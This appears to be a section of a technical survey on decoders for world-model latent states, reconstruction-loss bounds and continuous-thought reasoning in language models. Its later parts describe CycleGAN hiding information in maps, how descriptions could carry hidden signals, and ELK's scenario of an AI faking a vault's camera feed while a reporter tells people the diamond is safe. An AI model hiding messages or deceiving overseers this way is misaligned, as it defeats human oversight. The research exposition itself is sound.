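Agents that learn without reconstruction show how much a decoder can recover when training did not shape the latent states for it.

MuDreamer keeps most of DreamerV3 and adds two networks. One predicts the value of each latent state. The other predicts which action the agent took between the previous latent state and the new image, given both. These predictions train the encoder and the memory in place of the reconstruction loss. Burchi and Timofte also trained a decoder but, as in the DreamerV2 ablation, blocked its gradient so that it didn't affect the latent states.

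With plain backgrounds, the images look much like Dreamer's. The world model started from five real frames and predicted 59 more steps while the policy chose the actions. The decoder drew recognisable robots in plausible positions throughout. But when Burchi and Timofte put more weight on making the latent states predictable, the floor and the robot's shadow sometimes lost detail and became flat areas of colour.

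The images show that the robot's position can be decoded from the latent state. Burchi and Timofte conclude from them that the state contains all the necessary information about the environment, but the images alone can't establish this, and the claim rests on the agent's scores. The decoder did respond to what the states contained. Without the value and action predictions, the average score on 20 control tasks fell from 785 to 505, and the reconstructions got worse on most of the tasks. On some tasks, removing a normalisation step made the latent states nearly the same for every image, and the decoder could no longer reconstruct the observations.

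Dreamer-CDP, which the previous section mentioned, takes another route. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, have the encoder first turn each image into a continuous vector u. A predictor then estimates the next such vector, û, from the agent's memory, and training reduces the loss

L_CDP = −Σ cos(sg(uₜ₊₁), ûₜ₊₁)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and sg again marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. Hauri and Zenke also fitted a decoder with blocked gradients, purely for viewing. They show a few of its images beside those of Dreamer and of a version with neither loss, but draw no conclusions from them in the main text.

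These agents' scores vary with the type of task. In the table, the control and Atari results come from Burchi and Timofte, and the Crafter results come from Hauri and Zenke, who include some previously published figures. Crafter is another small game modelled on Minecraft, and its score gives extra weight to rare achievements.

| Test | DreamerV3 | MuDreamer | Dreamer-CDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 control tasks, average score | 739.6 | 784.7 | – |
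| The same with video backgrounds | 83.6 | 517.0 | – |
| 26 Atari games after two hours of play, average against a human | 112% | 126% | – |
| The same, median | 49% | 43% | – |
| Crafter score | 14.5% | 7.3% | 16.2% |
| Crafter total reward | 11.7 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Reconstruction hurts most when the image is full of moving detail irrelevant to the task. In Crafter, reconstruction does much better than MuDreamer. Hauri and Zenke suggest this may be because actions there give a weak training signal. Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and it collected less reward in total. When Hauri and Zenke removed Dreamer-CDP's new loss without restoring reconstruction, its score dropped to 3.2%.

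*R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces the decoder with a loss that matches each latent state to the encoder's output for the current image and discourages different entries from carrying the same information. The rest of the agent is identical to DreamerV3. Keller and colleagues compared it with NE-Dreamer and DreamerV3 by having agents explore without a task, then training policies for specific tasks inside the resulting world models. DreamerV3 generally did better, both in control tasks with body sensors and in Craftax with images, though R2-Dreamer did well in some transfers between tasks. This makes sense if nobody knows in advance which details will matter, because reconstruction preserves many useless details along with some that a later task needs.

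Freed and colleagues' agent, VIBES, discards even more detail. It is designed to give two situations the same latent state if they yield the same rewards for every action and lead to equivalent situations afterwards. Two images that look completely different may then produce nearly the same vector, and no decoder could recover from it which one the agent received. Freed and colleagues instead inspected the latent states through their nearest neighbours, the recorded situations with the most similar vectors. If the neighbours share a body position but have different backgrounds, the vector probably represents the position. This method avoids a decoder's errors, but it can show only recorded situations.

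### Decoders for MuZero

MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari, plans with latent states that nobody designed to resemble the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes its three networks. The first encodes the observation as a latent state, the second takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a reward, and the third predicts a value and a policy from each latent state. MuZero uses them to search through possible sequences of moves before it acts, so its rollouts, unlike Dreamer's, contribute directly to the choice of an action. But its rollouts involve no random draw, so when the game could continue in several ways, a single vector has to represent them all, and a decoder would tend to produce a blurred image.

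*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes how researchers tried to make these states visible in 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained a decoder together with MuZero and added a loss that encourages MuZero's predicted latent states to match those it computes from real observations. Compared with an ordinary MuZero trained for each game, the version with a decoder played slightly better in the two board games and had mixed results in the Atari games.

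The similar playing strength suggests that a developer could build a MuZero with viewable plans without making it play much worse. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary MuZero, because the additional losses can change the latent states. For example, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero made the world model more accurate, though planning contributed to performance in much the same way as before. In one variant without the added loss, the world model was so inaccurate that its errors built up over successive steps. Blocking the decoder's gradients would prevent its loss from changing the latent states.

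### How far to trust a post-hoc decoder

A bad image from a post-hoc decoder may be due to the decoder or to the latent vector. Bansal and colleagues took particular care to separate these two causes. After LePlanner's world model had been trained without reconstruction, they fitted decoders to its latent states for two tasks, TwoRooms, where an agent has to go through a doorway to reach a target, and PushT, where it pushes a T-shaped block. The controller never uses the decoded images.

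The TwoRooms decoder reached 54.8 decibels on episodes it had not seen in training. This measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a logarithmic version of the squared error. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it equals

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

A score of 54.8 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2% of the brightness range. Most of the picture never changes, so a decoder that ignored the latent state and always drew the average TwoRooms image would still score about 27. Bansal and colleagues therefore use the average image as a baseline and report how many times smaller the decoder's squared error is.

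| Decoder | Test images | Squared error | Error of the average image | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | Unseen episodes | 0.000006 | 0.00193 | 324 |
| PushT | Frames held back from the stored data | 0.00068 | 0.00482 | 7.1 |
| PushT | 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 |

In the two PushT rows, the decoder did better on frames held back from the stored data than on fresh ones, probably because neighbouring frames of a recording are often almost identical. Bansal and colleagues judge the decoder good enough to show where the block and the pusher are, but they do not treat blur in its images as evidence about the world model.

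They also print three rows of images for each rollout. The top row shows the real frames, the middle row shows the same frames after they pass through the encoder and decoder, and the bottom row shows the decoded predictions. Any difference between the top two rows comes from the encoder and decoder, not from a wrong prediction. In the TwoRooms example, the top two rows match throughout. The bottom row matches them after the first group of actions, but then the imagined agent gets stuck at the wall while the real one goes through the doorway.

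Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a smooth predictor that crosses walls when it shouldn't, which is hard to square with an agent that stalls at one. That the prediction went wrong is better supported than the reason for it. The distance between the predicted and the real latent states rose from 0.101 after the first group to at least 1.85 later, and this measurement doesn't involve the decoder. (The later groups were incomplete, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.)

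That independent measurement matters because the middle row tests the decoder only on latent states that come from real images. A predicted state may be unlike any of those, and the decoder may then draw it badly even if the state represents the situation correctly. Some of the remaining difference may therefore be the decoder's error, but Bansal and colleagues attribute all of it to the world model.

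The episode succeeded, ending just inside the permitted distance from the target. In that example, the controller carried out all five groups before planning again. When it replans after every group, it acts only on the part of the prediction that was accurate here. A decoded plan can therefore look wrong in frames that the agent would never act on.

### People as judges of imagined behaviour

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to do something harmful before anyone can mark it as harmful. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which people judge behaviour that hasn't happened. It requires a generative model that produces plausible starting situations and a dynamics model that predicts the result of each action. The dynamics model learns from existing recordings, so the agent being taught doesn't need to act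 yet.

The program uses both models to compose hypothetical behaviours, and a person gives each one a reward. A neural network learns to predict these rewards, and the cycle repeats until the predictions settle. An agent starts work in the real environment only after that, planning its actions to maximise the learned reward. Because the behaviours are hypothetical, the person can judge situations that would be rare or dangerous in reality. The two models also keep the examples realistic. Without that constraint, the search for informative examples could produce sequences that make no sense to the person judging them.

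Unlike someone reading a chain of thought, a person judging an imagined rollout sees what would happen but learns nothing about why the agent would do it. This avoids having to interpret motives, but the judgement can only be as accurate as the image. If a robot knocks a small glass off a table and the image omits the glass, the person will see a harmless movement and reward it. The reward network will then learn to assign high reward to similar movements, and the agent will learn to make them.

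Bansal and colleagues' middle row suggests a way to test for this. Researchers could ask people to label real recordings, and then to label the same recordings after a pass through the encoder and decoder. Wherever the labels differ, the images have lost something people needed to choose a label.

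## What a low reconstruction loss guarantees

Labeling images by hand is slow, whereas training already computes a reconstruction loss for every image. We can use information theory to state exactly what a low loss proves about the latent state.

### A minimum amount of information

Suppose an agent in a maze sees a red door, a blue door, a wall or a corridor, each a quarter of the time. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the view, so the uncertainty about it, called the entropy H(o) of the observation, is two bits. The mutual information I(s;o) is the average amount by which knowing the latent state s reduces this uncertainty. It is two bits if the state always identifies the view, and one bit if the state shows only whether the view is a door.

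An exact calculation would require p(o|s), the true probability of each observation given the latent state, which nobody knows for a real network. The decoder supplies its own estimate, q(o|s), and that is enough for a lower bound:

I(s;o) ≥ H(o) + E[log q(o|s)]

E is the average over matching pairs of latent states and observations. E[log q(o|s)] is the negative of the reconstruction loss, so a lower loss raises the bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) credits the bound to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov.

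The proof is short. By definition,

I(s;o) = H(o) + E[log p(o|s)]

Adding and subtracting E[log q(o|s)] gives

I(s;o) = H(o) + E[log q(o|s)] + E[log (p(o|s) / q(o|s))]

The last term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, averaged over latent states. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it never increases the right-hand side, and the remaining terms give the bound. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the same proof for networks that learn to score text, and adds that the two sides are equal only when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones.

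If a decoder predicts the observation better than anyone could without the vector, the improvement in bits is a lower bound on the information the vector contains about the observation. If the maze decoder always gives the correct view a probability of 1/2, the average logarithm is −1 bit, so the latent state carries at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the view. If the probability is only 1/4, the bound is zero. At 1/8 the bound is −1 bit, which is uninformative because mutual information can't be negative. A bad decoder therefore never shows that a state contains no information about the view.

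The bound holds for any decoder, including a post-hoc one, as long as the researcher measures the loss on new examples. A decoder that has memorised its training images can score well on them even if it would recover little from a new latent state.

### Low compared with what

The bound contains H(o), the entropy of the images, which is unknown for real images. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) write the bound as H − D, where D is the reconstruction loss. A loss is therefore evidence of information only if it is lower than the entropy of the images. A loss of 50 nats guarantees 450 nats of information if the images have an entropy of 500 nats, but guarantees none if their entropy is 50 nats.

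Hafner and colleagues derive the first Dreamer's image loss from this bound. Their objective favours latent states that carry information about the whole sequence of images and rewards, and penalises the information those states take from each new image. They drop the entropy because it doesn't depend on the network and so doesn't affect the gradient. Training therefore raises the bound, but its value remains unknown.

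For a single pixel the calculation is possible. If its brightness follows a bell curve with variance v, and the decoder's mean squared error is m, the bound becomes

I(s;o) ≥ ½ log₂(v/m)

If the error is a quarter of the variance v, the latent state must carry at least one bit of information about the pixel's brightness. Always guessing the average brightness gives an error of v, so this guarantee depends only on the ratio of the decoder's error to the error of that guess. This supports Bansal and colleagues' choice of the average image as a baseline. But the pixels of a real image don't follow bell curves and depend on their neighbours, so adding up the bits for each pixel over a whole image would be wrong.

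DreamingV2 matches a latent state to its image among K candidates, which doesn't require knowing the entropy of the images. Poole and colleagues prove that the matching score gives a lower bound on the mutual information between state and image, and that this bound cannot exceed log K. The first Dreamer trained on batches of 50 sequences of 50 images each. Picking the right image out of all 2,500 every time would show only that the state contains at least 11.3 bits of information about the image, even if it contained a thousand.

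Poole and colleagues also point out that comparing two vectors on the same images cancels the unknown entropy. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because each loss gives only a lower bound on the information in its vector. The vector with the higher loss may contain just as much information, in a form that is harder for the decoder to use.

### A small ball and a large error in brightness

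The bound measures how much information a state carries, but the few pixels that decide the task may account for little of that information. For example, a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels might show a white ball, two pixels wide and two high, on a black background. A decoder that draws everything except the ball is wrong by 1 at four pixels, so its squared error is 4 × 1² = 4. A decoder that draws the ball but gets every pixel's brightness wrong by 0.05 has a squared error of 4,096 × 0.05² = 10.24. An agent that has to catch the ball needs the second image, even though the first has the lower loss.

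The missing ball adds 0.00098 to the error averaged over all pixels, which is less than the error of Bansal and colleagues' PushT decoder on fresh frames. We therefore can't tell from an error of that size whether a four-pixel ball would appear.

Training may even favour leaving the ball out of the latent state. Suppose the ball jumps to a random place at every step. It has 63 × 63 = 3,969 possible positions, so recording its position takes ln 3,969 ≈ 8.3 nats that the dynamics predictor cannot predict. If a nat of divergence adds as much to the loss as one unit of squared error, recording the ball adds 8.3 to the loss and removes only 4. At a tenth of that weight, it adds 0.83, so recording the ball lowers the loss. Hafner and colleagues used the full weight for the first Dreamer's robot tasks and a tenth for Atari. The calculation leaves out the part of the divergence that Dreamer doesn't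 penalise, and most real balls move predictably enough to add far less to the loss. But it shows how a ball can disappear from the latent state as well as from the image, as probably happened in Cup Catch.

A researcher who cares about the ball can apply the bound to its position b instead of the image:

I(s;b) ≥ H(b) + E[log q(b|s)]

If the researcher places the ball at random, H(b) is known to be 8.3 nats. If a decoder then always gives the correct position a probability of one half, the state must carry at least 7.6 nats of information about that position. The method works for any fact the researcher can record, but someone must first think of that fact.

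### A key that no longer appears

An agent in a maze picks up a key and later stops in front of a blank wall. The screen doesn't show what the agent carries, but the recurrent part of the latent state still records whether it has the key. The actor receives this state, so the agent turns left towards a locked door if it has the key and right if it doesn't. The decoder draws the same wall in both cases, with every pixel correct.

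Even a perfect reconstruction loss leaves out whether the agent has the key, because the loss gives only a lower bound on what the state contains. The bound shows that the state contains information about the wall, but the state could contain any amount of further information. If the agent has the key half the time, the missing information is only one bit, but the next action depends entirely on it.

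A second decoder, trained to predict whether the agent has the key, could recover that information, but only a causal intervention would show whether the agent turns left because of the key.

### States the decoder never met in training

The bound averages over posterior states, so it guarantees nothing about the prior states of an imagined rollout. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the prior and posterior distributions, but they can still differ more than one would expect from its small values.

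Suppose that 90% of the dynamics predictor's draws look like the encoder's and the other 10% are states the encoder would never produce. The KL divergence is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats, well below DreamerV3's 1-nat floor, so the KL losses would not correct the error. If each step independently carries the same 10% risk, about 79% of 15-step rollouts (1 − 0.9¹⁵) would contain at least one such state, as would more than 99% of the 45-frame videos.

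The reason is the direction of the divergence. The divergence is large when the predictor rarely produces states that the encoder does produce, but stays small when the predictor occasionally produces states that the encoder doesn't. The decoder turns those states into images too, and the images may look normal. The states also enter the memory that the model uses to predict later steps.

These numbers describe what the loss permits, and a trained predictor may do much better, as the maze and robot videos suggest.

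### Details the vector doesn't contain

Alemi and colleagues trained autoencoders on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. In one series of experiments, they used a strong decoder that draws an image pixel by pixel and takes into account the pixels it has already drawn. Such a decoder can learn what digits look like and draw a convincing one without using the encoder's vector.

They measured two quantities. The distortion D is the reconstruction loss. The rate R is the average KL divergence between the encoder's probabilities for the vector and a common set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the image. R is an upper limit on the information in the vector, which gives

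H − D ≤ I ≤ R

Training minimised D + βR, so a larger β made information in the vector more expensive. Four runs used the same architecture:

| β | Rate R (nats) | Loss D (nats) | R + D | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Almost every pixel |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and the width of its strokes |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | A digit unrelated to the original |

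In the last run, the decoder reconstructed an 8 as a neatly drawn 3. The vector carried at most 0.0004 nats of information, so everything in the picture came from the decoder. In the run before that, it reconstructed a 2 as a similar 2 with an added loop at the bottom. This error is harder to notice because the digit is correct.

Alemi and colleagues estimate that the entropy of these images is at most 80.2 nats, so at a loss of 80.6 the bound does not guarantee any information. A weaker baseline would make the same loss look excellent, since predicting each of the 784 pixels by tossing a coin would give a loss of 543 nats. The sum R + D is also a poor guide because it was nearly the same for the run that kept the digit and the run that did not. Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting R and D separately.

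They also illustrate a useful check, decoding the same vector several times. A loop that appears in only some of the drawings must have come from the decoder. A loop that appears in all of them may still have come from the decoder, because a decoder trained only on digits will draw a digit every time, whatever the vector contains.

Dreamer's image decoder is less prone to inventing details, because it predicts all the pixels from the latent state at once and can't use one part of the image to predict the next. When the latent state lacks information, the decoder tends to produce blur, which the viewer can at least notice. A language model that writes descriptions of vectors is much closer to a strong decoder. It can produce a fluent, specific sentence even when the vector gives it no information.

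### Rebuilding a vector from a description

A continuous thought has no reference English text to train a decoder on, but researchers can instead train an autoencoder to reconstruct the thought vector itself. One network describes the vector in words, another rebuilds the vector from those words, and the loss measures the distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. Dreamer's loss rises if the decoder draws a blue door when the agent saw a red one, but the vector reconstruction loss doesn't measure whether the words are true.

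Suppose a language model has just four internal vectors, one for each operation of arithmetic, and the describing network has four sentences. A codebook assigns one sentence to each vector:

| Vector | What the model is doing | Codebook A | Codebook B |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Adding | "It is adding." | "It is subtracting." |
| v₂ | Subtracting | "It is subtracting." | "It is multiplying." |
| v₃ | Multiplying | "It is multiplying." | "It is dividing." |
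| v₄ | Dividing | "It is dividing." | "It is adding." |

With codebook B, the rebuilding network learns that "It is subtracting" stands for v₁ and returns v₁ exactly. Its loss is zero, as with codebook A. The loss is also zero for every other codebook that gives each vector its own sentence. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codebooks, including A and B. All four sentences are true in one of them, two are true in six, one is true in eight, and none are true in nine.

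Mutual information can't distinguish the true codebook from the others either, because in all 24 the sentence identifies the vector and so carries the full two bits about it. Poole and colleagues describe mutual information as unaffected by a change of representation, and swapping the sentences is such a change. With ten vectors, only one of the 3,628,800 codebooks is entirely true, while the share that is entirely false stays near 37%.

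These counts are not probabilities, because training doesn't choose a codebook at random. A describing network that starts out as an ordinary language model already uses "adding" to mean adding, and the loss may not push it to change that. In that case, the descriptions are true because of the network's starting point rather than the loss. Researchers have tested how much the starting point matters by beginning training from false descriptions.

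### Signals hidden in a map

CycleGAN, an early system that learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs, satisfied a loss of this kind in another way. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. Two more networks scored whether the results looked like real maps and photographs, and a reconstruction loss compared each original image with the version produced by translating it and then translating it back.

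The second network reconstructed the photographs from the maps suspiciously well. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, yet the second network put every dot back in its place. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

They then added noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photographs almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, ruined the reconstruction. Smooth noise did little harm, even though people recognise the map by its smooth areas.

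Thousands of photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden information can't contain enough detail to rebuild one particular photograph. The loss still penalized the networks for failing to rebuild it, so they learned to encode the missing details in the map in a form that the discriminators didn't detect. Chu and colleagues suggest adding an extra channel to the map to hold this information.

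Unlike codebook B, the map was broadly correct, but a person reading it saw only part of the information that passed between the two networks. A written description could carry a similar signal in its word order, punctuation or choice of synonyms. The equivalent of the JPEG test would be to paraphrase the description and measure how much worse the rebuilt vector becomes.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

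Labels from people can rule out false codebooks. If people know what the model is doing when it produces v₁ and v₂, only two of the 24 codebooks remain, and they differ only in which vector means "multiplying" and which means "dividing". People cannot label the vectors that would decide between them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, addresses this problem. *ARC's first technical report* summarises the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

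"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for people to operate. A predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video looks best.

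Some of those actions could put a fake diamond on the stand, or a picture in front of the camera. The predicted video would then correctly show a diamond in its place. To get this right, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, since the tampering is why the camera still shows a diamond. Even a perfect reconstruction loss wouldn't reveal the tampering, because it only guarantees information about what the camera records. A Dreamer agent in charge of the vault could represent the theft in its latent state while its decoder correctly drew an untouched diamond.

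The obvious remedy is to ask the model what it thinks, and EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes some version of this as the most common approach. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer.

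Two very different reporters would reach the same loss in this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond's position and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In the simple situations people are always right, so the two give the same answers. When the AI tampers with the camera in a way nobody could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares the choice between them to a coin flip.

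Labellers' mistakes would make training favour the simulator over the translator. If people answered 10 of 1,000 training questions incorrectly, training would penalise a perfect translator on those 10 but not a perfect simulator, which would reproduce the errors.

Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie with harder questions. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. A human operator thinks of three, exploits one of them and labels the result truthfully. Observers who think of three other weaknesses see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates them now gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates an observer patient enough to check all 100 would also pass this training. It would fail only when the AI exploited some fact about transistors that no person knows.

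*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also discusses penalising the reporter for complexity, which should favour a translator over a human simulator only until the predictor gets large enough. A human simulator has to contain a full model of how people interpret the world, whereas a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. That mapping grows with the predictor and the model of people doesn't, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

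They consider a limit on computation more promising, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They can still construct cases in which imitating people takes less computation, but they consider this counterexample much less decisive than the others and leave open whether cleverly chosen training questions would overcome it.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to install more cameras and point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would help, but expect it to fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the idea of having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

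A more basic objection to the report is that Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one possible predictor for which it fails, however unlikely that predictor is. The predictor in their main example does textbook probability calculations over a network of variables, which no real neural network does so neatly. They reply that a good strategy should work in the simple case too, and that a messier predictor would probably make honest reporting harder. This justifies the test for a strategy that must be guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

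According to Christiano and colleagues, some people who are optimistic about AI safety in practice expect a reporter trained on easy questions to keep answering honestly when the questions get harder. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. Experiments could support this view, but only in cases where the experimenters know the truth and the labellers don't.

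Others accept that the problem may arise for superhuman systems but hope to put off solving it. They would train only weaker systems, on tasks that people can break down into parts they understand, and use those systems to help solve the problem for stronger ones. This avoids the question of what a low loss guarantees, as long as nobody builds the stronger systems before the problem is solved.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful in 2021. They thought several of their ideas could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

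## How continuous thoughts differ from a world model's states

Dreamer's latent states must hold enough information to reconstruct every image, while a continuous thought only has to help a language model reach its answer. Coconut and CODI, the two best-known methods for training continuous thoughts, start from written reasoning and then replace it with continuous thoughts.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary language model ends each pass with a vector hₜ, its last hidden state. To get a word from it, the program multiplies hₜ by a matrix W, the vocabulary head, and converts the results into probabilities:

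p(next token) = softmax(W hₜ)

The language model picks a token, looks up that token's vector (its embedding) and passes the embedding to the first layer as the next input. This step discards everything in hₜ except the choice of token. In GPT-2, the small 2019 model used in most of these experiments, hₜ has 768 entries, while a choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits.

In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where hₜ itself becomes the next input, without the model choosing a word first. The first layer treats hₜ like a word's embedding, and the new hidden state at the end of the pass becomes the following input. A second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer. Hao and colleagues tried letting the model determine when to leave latent mode, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

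A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so training introduces them in stages. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, concerns a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is what he pays per year. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2/0.5 = 4, 12/4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. Coconut replaces each step with two vectors:

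| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Initial | All four written steps |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, then steps two to four |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, then steps three and four |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, then step four |
| Last | 6 thoughts |

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage k as

L = E[−log p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M | hₖ, x)]

where x is the question, s₁ to s_M are the written steps and hₖ is the latent state that has replaced the first k of them. The removed steps don't appear in the formula. At stage 1, the thoughts reduce the loss if they help the model predict "2/0.5 = 4" and the text after it. They probably need to convey the 2 for that, but training never checks whether anyone could recover "4 − 2 = 2" from them. Hao and colleagues point this out themselves and see it as an advantage, because the model may find better representations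 than human language offers.

The model still needs the written steps during training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages that gradually replace those steps with continuous thoughts, and trained GPT-2 with six thoughts from the start, it solved 14.4% of the GSM8K test problems, no better than the 16.5% it solved without reasoning.

### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replace the stages with a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the internal results of another. Here the same model plays both parts. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it learns to produce six continuous thoughts and then the answer. In both cases the phrase "The answer is:" precedes the answer, and training compares the hidden vectors at the colon:

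L_KD = (1/M) Σ |sg(h_teacher) − h_student|

The sum runs over the model's M layers, and sg again marks the part that training treats as fixed. By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its vectors contain the information it needs from the written steps, and the loss pushes the student's vectors towards the same values. Without this term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K drops from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also leave out the last written step, since the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. Putting the step back lowers accuracy to 31.7%.

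CODI therefore sets a target for the vectors at the colon but not for the six thoughts before it, which can take any values that lead to that target.

### Results, then and since

Early results with GPT-2 were encouraging on ProntoQA and ProsQA, two sets of logic puzzles with invented words. In one puzzle, the model must decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus from a list of statements like "Every terpus is a brimpus". Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require more searching than ProntoQA.

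| Test (GPT-2) | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Hao and colleagues | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | – |
| GSM8K, Shen and colleagues | 19.1% | 44.1% | – | 43.7% |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | – |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | – |

Coconut was also faster, taking 0.09 seconds per GSM8K problem against 0.26 for written reasoning. But the ProsQA result is weak evidence about continuous thoughts, because GPT-2 still scored 95.5% with the same staged training and no thoughts. On GSM8K, the version without thoughts scored only 21.6%, so the thoughts seemed to help there.

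The methods then did worse on larger models. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, CODI scored 55.6%, while written reasoning scored 61.6%. Coconut improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama only from 42.2% without reasoning to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models have had so much training on text that the switch to continuous thoughts is harder. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reports that Coconut's average over several tests fell from 50.3% on a smaller model to 41.5% at 8 billion parameters, below written reasoning. It attributes the drop to a mismatch between output and input vectors. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its vocabulary head, but many larger models use two, so their output vectors make poor inputs.

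More recent methods have narrowed the gap. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning above a billion parameters. Its method, LOTUS, comes within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K at 3 billion parameters and finishes the reasoning 2.5 times faster. At 8 billion, *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) reports 81.6% for latent reasoning and 15.5% for written reasoning when both are limited to 512 steps. That comparison mostly measures brevity, because written reasoning takes a median of 748 steps to reach a correct answer when it has room to finish.

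### Several branches at once

Hao and colleagues made a stronger claim about ProsQA, that one continuous thought can encode several search paths at once. In one puzzle, the first step from "Alex" can lead to lempus, sterpus, zhorpus or grimpus. The researchers switched the model to text after one thought and recorded the probability of each word. Lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, the most probable word was rorpus, at 0.87, which is reached through grimpus. The model had apparently kept grimpus as a candidate even when lempus was more probable, much like a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

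Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a transformer can work like this. The task is to find which of two destinations can be reached from a starting point, given a list of one-way links between n points. They assume that the points' embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1. If a thought is the sum of the embeddings for A and B, its dot product is 1 with either of them and 0 with any other point's embedding. The sum therefore records exactly which points the search has reached. In their construction, each pass adds every point one link further on, so a two-layer transformer needs only D thoughts, where D is the longest distance between two points. The best known method for written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth takes on the order of n² steps.

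(They call such a sum a superposition. As *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) points out, interpretability researchers use the same word for something mathematically different, the way networks store many features in one vector.)

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may not have them. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found signs of several branches only in small models trained from scratch. In a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text, the final answer dominated the readings from the first thought on, so the model seemed to have solved the puzzle before it started thinking. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the original measurement on a control model that received fixed placeholder tokens in place of its own hidden states, and found the same search-like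 pattern.

That undermines the original evidence. Any language model that is unsure of the next word spreads its probability over several words, and it can work those out from the question, which it can still access after the thought. A continuous thought can hold several branches, but there is little evidence that thoughts in fine-tuned language models do so.

### Side by side with Dreamer

| | DreamerV3's latent state | Continuous thought (Coconut, CODI) |
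|---|---|---|
| An outside observation to rebuild at each step? | Yes, in training: the image from that moment | No, nothing new arrives after the question |
| Did a decoder shape the vectors? | Yes, through the reconstruction loss | No, the later text and the answer did |
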